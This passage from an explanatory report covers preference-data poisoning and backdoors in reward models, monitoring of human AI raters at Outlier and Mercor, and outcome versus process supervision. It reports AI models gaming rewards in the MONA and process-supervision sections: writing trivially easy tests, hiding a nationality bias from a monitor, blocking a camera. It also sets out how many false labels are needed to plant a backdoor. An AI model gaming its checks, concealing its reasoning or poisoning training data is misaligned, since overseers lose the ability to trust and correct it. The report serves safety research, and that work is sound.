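Process signals are more promising against groups. Several accounts that share a device or an internet address may belong to one person. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* describes methods that find such accounts by clustering, and others that look for known patterns of collusion in the network of workers and tasks. Timing could also help, since five accounts that give the same unusual verdict on the same subject within a few minutes are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently.

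Both signals also have innocent explanations. Flatmates share an internet connection, and when a vendor releases tasks in batches, many people will work on the same subject at once. But unlike response time on a single task, these signals are evidence about whether raters act independently, which agreement alone can't verify. A developer could count linked accounts as one rater when estimating reliability, without deciding whether anyone cheated.

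Where raters can choose their tasks, recording which ones they take or skip might also help, because a rater who lies only about one topic has to find tasks on that topic. Experts also seek out their own subject, so the record could only be used to decide where to place more gold questions.

### How many false labels it takes

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. Much of the research on poisoned preference labels concerns backdoors, which are hidden faults that appear only when a prompt contains a certain cue. Rando and Tramèr simulated a malicious rater who gave false labels on harmful prompts. When these labels made up 0.5% of the data, the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers fell from 75% to 44% on prompts containing the cue.

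Corrupting the finished language model was harder and took about 5% false labels in models of up to 13 billion parameters, though fewer were enough if they all concerned one harmful topic or if training ran longer. The reward model remained as accurate as before on ordinary prompts, even with 10% false labels, so a standard test would not have revealed the fault.

Other researchers have reported lower figures. *SAFER* (2025) cites one study in which poisoning 0.5% of the data planted a backdoor in a language model trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and another in which flipping 0.3% of labels was enough to manipulate a model. One rater in a pool of 300 supplies about 0.3% of the labels. But the labels flipped in the second study were selected for their effect, while a rater can falsify labels only on the items they receive.

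In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models with 3% or 5% poisoned data. In one test, they tried to make a model mention a particular company or political subject when the cue appeared. Averaged over four such targets, mentions rose by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not reliably safer. In one family, the 14-billion-parameter model was far more affected than the smallest, while in another the larger model was less affected. This test altered the wording of the preferred answers, so it is most relevant to raters who write or correct text.

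Fu and colleagues also found that the effect grew exponentially with the share of poisoned data, and concluded that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model's behaviour. Their formulas don't really support that conclusion. For one model and one target, an extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplied the number of mentions by about four, but an extra tenth of a point would have raised it by only about 15%.

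These shares also limit what a cautious saboteur can achieve. Someone who lies on only 2% of their items is hard to catch, but 75 out of 300 raters would have to do so before false labels made up 0.5% of the data. Even if all 300 did, the share would be only 2%. To reach 5%, saboteurs would have to lie more often, which would make them easier to find. The main exception is projects where raters write their own prompts, because a few people could supply most of the data on a rare subject.

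### Defences and their costs

Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers, so that a lone saboteur could no longer choose both the subject and the label.

Changing the training method has helped less. Fu and colleagues tried five ways of training on preferences, including one designed for noisy labels. The noisy-label method reduced the average damage from a backdoor only from 30.0 to 28.6 points, compared with 22.7 for the best of the five. Such methods are generally designed for random errors, whereas a saboteur's errors are all in the same direction. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead estimates each rater's reliability from conflicting labels, much as Dawid and Skene did, and gives better-supported labels more weight in training. This should work against raters who always invert their answers, but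 it relies on agreement between raters, so it has the same difficulty with selective lies and collusion.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a way to limit the harm from false labels without trying to identify them. For a simple kind of model, flipping a label changes the training signal by an amount that depends only on how different the two answers are. A developer can therefore rank all the pairs by how much harm a false label would do, then remove the pairs where it would do the most or give them less weight.

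They tested this by flipping 30% of 160,000 labels, which they describe as a severe stress test, and measured how far the resulting model diverged from one trained on clean labels. When the false labels fell on the most sensitive pairs, removing those pairs cut the divergence by 88% and giving them less weight cut it by 59%. When the false labels were chosen to push the model towards a particular target, these two methods improved on a simpler safeguard by only 9% and 5%.

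The defence also discards honest labels on the pairs whose answers differ most, which may be the most informative ones. In further tests, Yang and colleagues found that the defence was worthwhile when 20% to 30% of labels were false, but that at smaller shares it could do more harm than the attack. A handful of saboteurs among hundreds of raters would fall well below 20%. The developer must also guess the maximum number of false labels in advance. The mathematical guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low, and the defence discards more honest labels if it is too high.

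Another approach is to remove the motive. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes payment rules designed to make honest answers the most profitable. These may work on raters who care mostly about money, but the contractor who spoke to Cox wanted to sabotage the models' training, and a better bonus might not have changed that.

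## Monitoring of AI trainers at Outlier and Mercor, and how workers respond

The companies that supply raters to AI developers can record far more about those raters than an academic survey does. One of the largest suppliers is Outlier, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. More than 900,000 freelancers write prompts and rank and correct chatbot answers there for customers including Meta, OpenAI and Google. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about how Scale monitors these freelancers. Scale denies the allegations.

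### What Outlier records

In its announcement of the complaints, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb accuses Scale of collecting huge amounts of personal data and forcing workers through an invasive biometric check before they can earn money. Each complaint concerns one worker. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that noyb sent one complaint each to the data-protection regulators of France, Italy and the Netherlands, and two to Austria's. Scale has no main office in the European Union, so no single regulator takes the lead.

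Noyb's five complaints against Scale AI object to tracking software, repeated identity checks and unanswered requests for personal data. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) summarises a report by Reuters, which saw the complaints. Up to 19 trackers allegedly monitor people while they work, and the software records key presses and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group that studies platform work and helped with the complaints, found that it could reconstruct a video of a whole session from the resulting file.

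DiPLab had published its own report on 15 October with Reversing.Works, a group that does technical investigations for unions. That report is based on 35 interviews and lists 16 tracking programs, according to *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), an article by the Italian outlet IrpiMedia. It's not clear why the two counts differ. Companies often use session replays to find faults in their websites, so a recording doesn't mean that anyone uses it to judge raters. But the report describes an automated system that assigns tasks based on people's performance and behaviour. If that's right, the records could affect who gets work even if nobody watches a replay.

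Scale told the news site The Register that the claims were unfounded and inaccurate, and that it discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent. No regulator had ruled by 28 October, and none had established any wrongdoing by 3 November, when Popular AI reviewed the dispute.

*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) compared the complaints with Outlier's own notices, in which Outlier acknowledges a different kind of monitoring. On some projects, a tool takes a screenshot about once a minute and sometimes records video. The screenshots can include other tabs, notifications and personal material. Scale says this tool can't record sound, the webcam or any key presses that don't show on the screen. Scale's statement doesn't contradict the allegation about key presses, which concerns other software.

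Screenshots taken once a minute will miss many brief events. If a rater looks at a chatbot for 20 seconds, the chance that a screenshot captures it is about one in three. If the rater does this ten times, the chance of at least one revealing screenshot is about 98%, though it is zero if the chatbot is on a phone.

Honest raters also risk being flagged by mistake. Under Outlier's notice, automated flags can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single image. Someone who works 20 monitored hours a week generates about 1,200 images. Even if the software wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 images from honest raters, and its mistakes were independent, about 11% of honest raters working those hours would get at least one false flag each week. Scale deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, so the images that might explain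 a flag could be gone by the time a rater disputes it.

Mercor, which supplied two of the contractors Cox interviewed, has not explained how it confirms that a contractor has used AI. So its contractors can't tell whether Mercor uses the time-tracking software Futurism reported on only to calculate their pay, or could also use it as evidence against them.

### Pay, identity and answer quality

A record that works well for one purpose may be useless for another:

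| Record | Main purpose | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen timer | Pay | How long the timer ran | Whether the rater was reading |
| Identity document and facial video | Identity | That the account holder was at the camera | Who does the work afterwards |
| Screen image every minute | Pay and fraud | What was on that screen at that moment | Anything on a phone or second computer |
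| Key presses and mouse movements | Disputed | How text and clicks reached the page | Where the judgement came from |

Popular AI, citing Reuters, reports that Scale responded to the complaints by saying it uses verification and monitoring to prevent fraud, keep clients' material confidential and pay people accurately. Scale did not list the quality of the answers as a reason. A rater can pass every pay and identity check and still click at random, so a developer that buys ratings from a closely monitored workforce still needs gold questions.

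Monitoring for pay can even make the answers worse, because it gives people reasons to change how they work.

### Working against the clock

The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 people who train AI for Outlier and its competitors. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, Outlier workers describe an on-screen timer made by Hubstaff. Workers who ran out of time could either abandon the task and stop earning or continue at a lower rate. On some projects, those who still hadn't finished after the extra time got nothing. One teacher in the United States spent two hours reworking a document that the system had flagged as containing two errors. The teacher found only one and ran out of time, with no prospect of being paid.

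A former Outlier worker, whom IrpiMedia calls Clara, described similar rules. Workers interviewed for the DiPLab report said that tasks usually had a limit of about 20 minutes and that going over it halved the pay. Outlier releases tasks in batches that several people can see at once, so Clara finished each one as fast as possible before others took the rest.

Suppose a 20-minute task pays $10, or $30 an hour, and going over the time limit halves the whole payment. A rater who takes 25 minutes earns $5, or $12 an hour. A rater who is about to finish on time and notices a doubtful date in an answer would lose $5 by stopping to check it.

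Bonuses can have the same effect. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for DiPLab, told Reuters that workers had described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, or 50 cents to a dollar extra per task. A worker who didn't sleep would have just over seven minutes for each task, or just under five with eight hours off. Some tasks may be short enough, but 200 tasks of 20 minutes each would take nearly 67 hours.

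Time limits are also a problem outside Outlier. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Many had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those workers said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer.

Time limits also make response time less useful for finding careless raters. In an invented example, 9% of raters are careless. Without a limit, 40% of careful raters and 95% of careless ones finish within 20 minutes, so a rater who finishes that quickly has a 19% chance of being careless. If the company then halves the pay for going over 20 minutes, 90% of careful raters and 99% of careless ones finish in time, and a rater who does so has only about a 10% chance of being careless.

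These careful raters are actually working faster, not forging their times as someone might to hide copied text. Working faster will make some of their answers worse, but a developer who saw only the logs might conclude that the workforce had become more efficient.

If pay depends on recorded minutes up to a limit, a rater who finishes early may have a reason to let the timer run, since that earns more than submitting at once. Careless raters who did this would look slower and more careful than they are. None of the workers AlgorithmWatch quotes describes doing this, but people are less likely to volunteer that they padded their hours than that they had to rush.

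All the evidence on rushing comes from interviews with workers. Their accounts of the pay rules are fairly convincing, because workers in different countries described much the same rules. But the interviews can't show how much rushing harmed the ratings. Measuring that would require comparing accuracy on similar tasks with and without a time limit.

### Work that the timer leaves out

Outlier workers in five countries told AlgorithmWatch that they were unpaid for most of their training and meetings. A British student called John estimated that over three months he spent 36 hours on paid work and 12 on unpaid training. At his starting rate of $15 an hour, that comes to $11.25 an hour once the training is included. Workers in Portugal, the United States and Germany estimated that they earned less, about $4 to $7 an hour. A former contractor, Steve McKinney, made similar allegations about unpaid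 training and overtime in a lawsuit against Scale in December 2024.

Unpaid preparation makes recorded time harder to interpret. Two raters might each record six minutes on a comparison, even though one spent an unpaid hour studying the project's instructions beforehand and the other never opened them. If preparation makes the careful rater faster, a rule that flags quick work could flag that rater instead of the one who skipped the instructions.

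Workers can pause the timer, so they could also hide some of the time they spend on a task. Someone who needs 24 minutes for a task with a 20-minute limit could pause the timer and think for four. AlgorithmWatch mentions pausing only for breaks, so this is just a possibility. It would be a serious problem if the company used recorded times to set its limits, because the task would appear to take 20 minutes and the limit would seem long enough.

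Task timers also don't record the time workers spend waiting for tasks. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they got paid when no tasks were available. A language worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that some people stay up all night to catch new tasks. A rater who starts at four in the morning after hours of waiting may be tired enough to make mistakes, but the timer counts only from the start of the session.

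### Accounts that other people use

Outlier pays people according to where they live, so someone in a poor country can earn more with an account from a rich one. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* posed as buyers and sellers in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade these accounts. One WhatsApp group had about 1,000 members.

A man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account in the name of a reporter posing as a resident of Spain. He used the reporter's phone number and a residential proxy, which makes an internet connection appear to come from a private home. The reporters stopped when Outlier's system required a photo of an identity document. In a second test, they paid $100 for a ready-made account. The seller demanded another $50 and never handed over the account.

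The reporters then advertised for people to work on an account in return for 40% of its earnings. Six people in Kenya answered. One said he had been working on a Canadian account whose owner gave him half the pay, and another sent images as proof that he had used an Italian one.

AlgorithmWatch established first-hand that people advertise accounts and try to open them under other people's names. It is less certain that people using someone else's account do much of the work on Outlier, because the evidence is claims and images from people who were looking for business, in a market where at least one seller was a fraud.

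If accounts do change hands, a developer loses one of its best guides to quality. Goyal and colleagues found that a worker's past accuracy was a better predictor than any behavioural model, but an account's history can't be used to judge someone who has just taken it over. A sudden change in typing rhythm might reveal the handover, but not if several family members have shared the account from the start, because there is no single person's rhythm to compare with.

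One person may also run many accounts. A man called Mugo told the reporters that Outlier had blocked 40 of the accounts he managed for a team in Kenya. If two accounts run by the same person judge the same item, their agreement provides as little evidence as agreement between raters who collude.

Someone using another person's account can still do good work. The man with the Canadian account said that outsiders lose their accounts when they submit poor work, which gives them a reason to be careful. A skilled outsider may also be better at a mathematics question than the account's owner. But if a project needs native Italian speakers, or opinions from people who live in Spain, an outsider's label would be misleading however carefully they chose it.

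Mugo's story also suggests that the monitoring catches some of this trade. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it checks everyone's identity and uses "real-time behavioral signals" to detect fraud. Mugo was sure that his proxies weren't the problem but couldn't work out what was. Keeping the signals secret may have helped here, as it is meant to help with signs of AI writing on OpenAI's projects. But this is only Mugo's account, and he also claimed to be a project lead at Remotasks, Outlier's sister company, which had shut down its Kenyan business in March 2024.

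Location checks are easier to get around. AlgorithmWatch explains that work platforms recognise and block ordinary VPNs, which hide a user's location, but residential proxies are harder to spot. So an honest rater who uses a VPN for privacy may be more likely to lose access than someone who has paid for a proxy.

Repeated face checks would make a sold account much less useful, because the buyer can't pass them without the seller. They would do less to stop account rental, because the owner, who takes a share of the pay, can appear on camera when asked. A platform could check more often and at unpredictable times, but workers already complain about the repeated face checks.

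### The dispute over whether monitoring is justified

The trade in accounts supports Scale's argument about fraud. Scale also needs to protect its clients' material. It says it does not sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models, and it told Reuters that contributors switch on the screen recording themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive* quotes a statement in which Scale describes contributors as people "who choose when and how much they work".

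Le Bonniec disputes that freedom, telling Reuters that people work when the platform has tasks and wants them done. In noyb's announcement, he argues that Europeans would find this kind of surveillance unacceptable in any other form of employment, and that it continues only because the system is deliberately opaque.

Scale's reasons are much stronger for some records than for others. Checking an identity document clearly helps against the trade in accounts, and a screen image can support a claim for hours worked. But the complaints also concern trackers that allegedly send TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook identifiers and details of the pages where people are working. Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb, asks in Rijo's report, "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" It's hard to see how the trackers would prevent fraud or make pay more accurate, and sending page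 details to outside companies fits badly with protecting clients' secrets.

Outlier's privacy policy describes sharing personal information with social-media and advertising networks for marketing. That supports Scale's claim that it disclosed the practice, but disclosure alone doesn't make the sharing lawful.

### What European law requires

The main law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which can apply to a company outside the EU that monitors people inside it. A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data and may collect only the data it needs for that purpose.

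Consent can be a legal basis for monitoring, but only if people give it freely. The company's legitimate interests can be another, but it must weigh them against the individual's rights. Scale stressed consent in its public response, but Outlier's screen-monitoring notice relies on legitimate interests instead, as Popular AI points out. Workers who refuse the monitoring can stay on the platform but can't do paid sessions on projects that require it. Consent would therefore be a weak basis, since refusing can cost workers money.

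If a company relies on legitimate interests to justify monitoring, much depends on what a less intrusive check could achieve. To calculate pay, the company needs to know when work starts and stops, but it doesn't need to record every mouse movement. Whether it needs behavioural records to check answer quality depends on the task. When an experienced rater makes simple choices, behaviour adds so little to a known record of accuracy that it would be hard to call mouse tracking necessary. Paste records are easier to defend when people write long answers, because the text alone may not reveal who wrote it.

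Separate EU privacy rules generally require a website to get consent before storing or reading tracking data on someone's device, unless the service strictly needs that data. The advertising trackers would have difficulty qualifying for that exception.

The GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data used to identify a person, such as measurements of a face. A company cannot rely on legitimate interests alone and normally needs explicit consent or one of a few narrow exceptions. Outlier uses a company called Persona to compare workers with their documents, and its policy allows it to keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact. It is doubtful that workers consent freely if they must accept the face scan or give up the job. Their consent would be more convincing if they could prove their identity another way.

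The complaint about access requests is the simplest to judge. The GDPR gives a company one month to answer, or three in complicated cases. Bot Mutiny reports that four workers asked for their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and that, according to the complaints, none got a reply. If that is true, even the three-month deadline had passed for all four by October. Access also matters for accuracy, because raters need to see the record to correct it, for example by explaining that a suspicious pause was a phone call.

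The EU may loosen some of these rules through a proposed package called the Digital Omnibus. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once* argues that most of the package's amendments would lower protection for individuals, and that the package neglects workers.

A newer law, the Platform Work Directive, deals with monitoring more directly. *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* reports that data workers pressed for its adoption at a forum in the European Parliament in February 2024. The EU adopted it later that year. Its rules on automated monitoring cover self-employed people as well as employees, so a platform can't avoid them by calling raters freelancers. Other parts, such as its health and safety rules, protect only people with an employment relationship. The directive also makes it easier for freelancers to argue that they are really employees.

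The directive bars platforms from using automated systems to process private conversations, or to collect data when a person is neither working nor offering to work. A screen image that includes a personal message could break this rule. The directive also bars platforms from identifying someone by searching a database of faces, but it does not bar them from checking a face against the person's own identity document. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, so Outlier would break the rules if its software suspended an account after a single image without a human decision. When an automated system supports such a decision, or a refusal to pay, the platform must give its reasons in writing.

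EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It binds governments rather than companies, so in a country that missed the deadline, a rater generally can't rely on it directly in a claim against a private platform.

The directive also covers only work done in the EU. A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier suspended their account for breaking its policy after they had spent about three days comparing chatbot answers and were owed $20 to $30. The worker asked why, got no proper answer and never received the money. A rater in France could demand written reasons for such a suspension once the directive is part of French law.

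## Supervising the reasoning of AI models and of human forecasters

Developers who train a model to reason have much the same choice as companies that monitor raters. They can reward the model for its final answer (outcome supervision) or for the separate steps of its written reasoning (process supervision). Managers can likewise hold people to account for their results or for the way they work. Researchers have compared the two approaches in experiments with models and with people. The experiments weren't about monitoring raters, so their results are a guide to it only where the situations are similar.

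### Rewarding the steps

Suppose a model has to add 6 to 15% of 80. It writes that 15% of 80 is 14, and that 14 plus 6 is 20. The right answer is 18, so an outcome label marks the whole solution wrong, while step labels show that the mistake is in the first line. If the model had made a second mistake and written that 14 plus 6 is 18, it would have earned full marks under outcome supervision. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style review, defines the two rewards in essentially this way:

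outcome reward = 1 if the final answer is correct, 0 if not

process reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

where r₁ is the score for the first step, r₂ the score for the second, and so on.

In *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant, gave two reasons to prefer process supervision. The first is that some important tasks have no outcome to learn from. Nobody can train a model to predict the effects of a policy over 30 years by waiting to see what happens. People already trust some things without seeing similar ones succeed. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

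Ought's second reason is that a capable system may learn to game any measure of outcomes. If tampering with a sensor or misleading an institution is an easier way to get a higher score than doing the job, training will eventually push the system to do it. Ought therefore wanted developers to break long tasks into short pieces that people understand, and to judge whether each piece was the right thing to do.

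Ought also saw why developers might not do this. They can almost always improve a particular score by training the whole system at once, but the parts then no longer have separate meanings. Ought hoped that advanced process-based systems would reject such changes to themselves. A reader of Ought's Alignment Forum version doubted this, because the system's maintainers would be under strong pressure to train for the outcome. In mathematics and programming, the reader has mostly proved right.

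### Two early experiments on mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two approaches on school arithmetic problems. They trained one version of a language model to imitate complete worked solutions, a form of process supervision. They gave another version only five worked examples, then trained it on those of its own solutions that ended in the right number.

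For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers chose one by majority vote on the final answer or with the help of a reward model. They trained one reward model to predict whether the final answer would be right and another on step labels from raters, who marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Raters then looked for faulty reasoning in solutions that had reached the right answer, checking 200 from each system.

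| What the model learned from | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

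Compared with learning from final answers alone (outcome supervision), learning from worked solutions barely changed how often the final answer was right, but it made faulty reasoning much rarer. One model trained on final answers got a question about face masks right with reasoning that included the line "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". Outcome supervision took far less labeling, though, because it needed only the final number for each problem instead of a whole solution.

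The figures for faulty reasoning are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 11.4% is an average. Both raters found a mistake in 4.8% of those solutions and at least one did in 18.0%, so they disagreed about 13.2%. Step labels can be as noisy as other human feedback. Before training the step reward model, Uesato and colleagues discarded about a fifth of the labels because the rater often disagreed with others or the problem was ambiguous.

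The outcome reward model also judged steps fairly well. Its predictions matched the raters' step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad reasoning is less likely to lead to a bad result. For instance, a model may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

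In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. They collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. Raters mostly saw solutions that looked convincing but had the wrong answer, since labeling obvious mistakes would have done little to improve the reward model. For most of the project, raters stopped labeling a solution at the first wrong step.

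The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. A solution with ten steps, each 98% likely to be right, scores 0.82, and one with twenty such steps scores 0.67, so a longer solution needs a higher probability at each step to get the same score. Choosing among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, the reward model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time.

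Lightman and colleagues also tested the step reward model on 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions to each. It chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The gap between the two reward models is about 21 questions. The outcome reward model was not a strong baseline, since it did worse than the majority vote in calculus, chemistry and physics.

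The two reward models had also been trained on different solutions. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, using labels from the large step reward model. Process supervision again did better, whatever the amount of data. But a model doesn't get tired or misread the instructions, so this test does not show how well the method works with careless raters.

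Lightman and colleagues judged their own raters by the labels they produced. Before the main phase, each rater had to label 30 gold questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. The researchers gave raters more gold questions during the main phase and removed those whose quality fell too far.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions and never trained GPT-4 to score well on it. The result therefore shows that step labels can produce a good filter, but not what a model would learn if it were trained to pass that filter.

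### Step rewards since 2025

DeepSeek trained an influential reasoning model without rewarding the quality of its steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which earned rewards only for a correct final answer and for formatting its reasoning and answer correctly. During training, its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they judged outcomes or steps, because models in long training runs learn to exploit them and retraining the reward models is expensive.

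*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports two more reasons DeepSeek gave for abandoning step reward models. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard. DeepSeek still used reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, which no simple rule can check. But it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

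Researchers are still working on step rewards. *GRAIL* (2026) reports that step reward models do better than outcome reward models on complex benchmarks but remain difficult to scale. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on the scores from a step reward model can exploit that reward model's flaws without reasoning any better. *BioPRM* (2026) applies step labels to biology laboratory protocols and cites benchmarks that have exposed weaknesses in learned step checkers.

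*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method for programming tasks that gives no reward for reasoning, however good, unless the finished program is correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses programmed checks instead of a learned model to judge reasoning steps, so it needs no step labels.

Having people label each reasoning step is expensive, so developers often generate step labels automatically. In one common method, a model continues from a given step many times, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains a step checker without step labels, by training only on whether whole solutions are right.

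These methods save money but weaken Ought's case for process supervision. Scoring a step by whether it leads to a good result is still outcome supervision, applied to single steps. If a trick raises the measured result, the step that sets up the trick will score well too. This problem matters more for AI agents that act in the world than it does in mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent was correct, so researchers estimate its value from what happened later.

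### Approval before the outcome

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to keep outcomes out of the step rewards. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA trains it to choose the action with the highest value of

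reward now + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing the consequences, of how useful the action will be. The model can still carry out long plans, but training favours only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. It earns nothing for setting up a later trick that the overseer doesn't understand.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three artificial settings. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. With MONA, its programs passed fewer of its own tests but did better on hidden tests of whether they worked.

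In another setting, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model described otherwise identical applicants more or less favourably depending on nationality, which let nationality influence its later decision. After training with MONA, changing the nationality did not change the model's decisions. In the third setting, a simple simulated grid, an agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block a camera so that it could collect a reward twice.

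In the loan setting, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers once reversed this penalty by accident, and the model still hid the information, so the penalty was probably not the main cause. In general, though, penalising a model for what its reasoning reveals can teach the model to stop revealing it.

MONA depends on keeping the approval separate from the results. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the loan decisions of a frozen model, the hidden use of nationality returned. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing a program that looks up the expected test results. The model still has a reason to make a bad step look good to the overseer, and MONA may miss excellent strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, but think developers may need it for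 much more capable ones.

### Holding forecasters to account

People under process accountability expect to justify how they reached a decision, while people under outcome accountability expect to be judged only on the result. Earlier psychological research mostly favoured process accountability. In those experiments, people accountable for outcomes thought less carefully and were more likely to stick with a failing investment. But the experiments typically lasted one session and used stable tasks with a known best method.

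A much longer experiment complicated this advice. It was part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 participants could estimate the probabilities of up to 137 events, such as North Korea testing a long-range missile. Researchers randomly assigned people to be accountable for their accuracy, their forecasting process, or both equally. A comparison group was not accountable for either.

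The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with two possible answers, it is

2 × (1 − p)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.5. The scores below are for the average forecast of each group. The last column shows the probability that someone would have to give the right answer every time to earn the same score on such questions.

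| Accountable for | Brier score (lower is better) | Equivalent probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.41 | 55% |
| Process | 0.33 | 59% |
| Process and outcome | 0.30 | 61% |
| Outcome | 0.28 | 63% |

The first row is the least reliable comparison because the researchers recruited that group separately, did not assign people to it at random and gave them no forecasting training. Other differences between the groups might explain the gap, but training alone probably doesn't, because trained and untrained groups that were accountable for outcomes scored about the same.

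The advantage of outcome accountability was smaller for individuals than for group averages. People accountable for process had only slightly worse Brier scores than those accountable for outcomes, and the two groups did not differ reliably on a second measure of accuracy. They did about equally well on early questions, where the researchers had expected process accountability to help, but the outcome group did better on later ones.

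Half of each person's process score was based on how often they updated a forecast and how many links they included, news stories they opened and explanations they wrote. The other half was based on trained forecasters' ratings of how useful the explanations were and how well they applied the training guidelines.

The researchers chose the counts because they correlated with accuracy in the tournament's first three years. During the experiment, in each group, people who reported following the guidelines more often were also more accurate. Yet people scored entirely on good process were less accurate than those held accountable only for results. Rewarding a habit that is common among good forecasters therefore does not necessarily make people more accurate.

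Differences in feedback may also have affected the result. People accountable for outcomes received accuracy scores about three times a month. Those accountable for process received a process score once a month and learned how each question turned out, but did not get a detailed breakdown of their accuracy until the tournament ended. Better guidelines might also have changed the result.

Process accountability did improve the explanations. When other forecasters read one, they changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time if its author was accountable for process and 8.2% if its author was accountable for outcomes. About 85% of these changes made the reader more accurate, and the average improvement was similar for both groups. So explanations written under process accountability helped readers more often, even though their authors were not better forecasters.

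Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments with 1,080 participants, 422 of them from the tournament. They found no significant overall difference between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability did better by about half a standard deviation in the six experiments with complex tasks, and process accountability did better by nearly one standard deviation in the three with simple tasks.

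That pattern is a weak basis for deciding how to treat raters. Results varied greatly among tasks of similar complexity, and two reviewers judged how complex each task was, ranking the invention of product ideas as the simplest. It is hard to guess how they would have classified choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

### What raters, models and forecasters have in common

A step label in mathematics marks a step of the reasoning as right or wrong, whereas a keystroke log records only traces of the work, such as long pauses. A pause is neither right nor wrong, and it is useful only if careful and careless raters pause differently when they give the same answer. The success of step labels is therefore not evidence that keystroke logs work.

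A rater's written explanation is closer to a model's reasoning steps. A developer could ask raters why they preferred one answer and have someone judge their reasons, as the tournament did with forecasts. But a good explanation may not be the rater's real reason for the choice. Uesato and colleagues similarly warn that a model's written steps do not necessarily represent the computation that produced its answer. A rater can also get the explanation from a chatbot.

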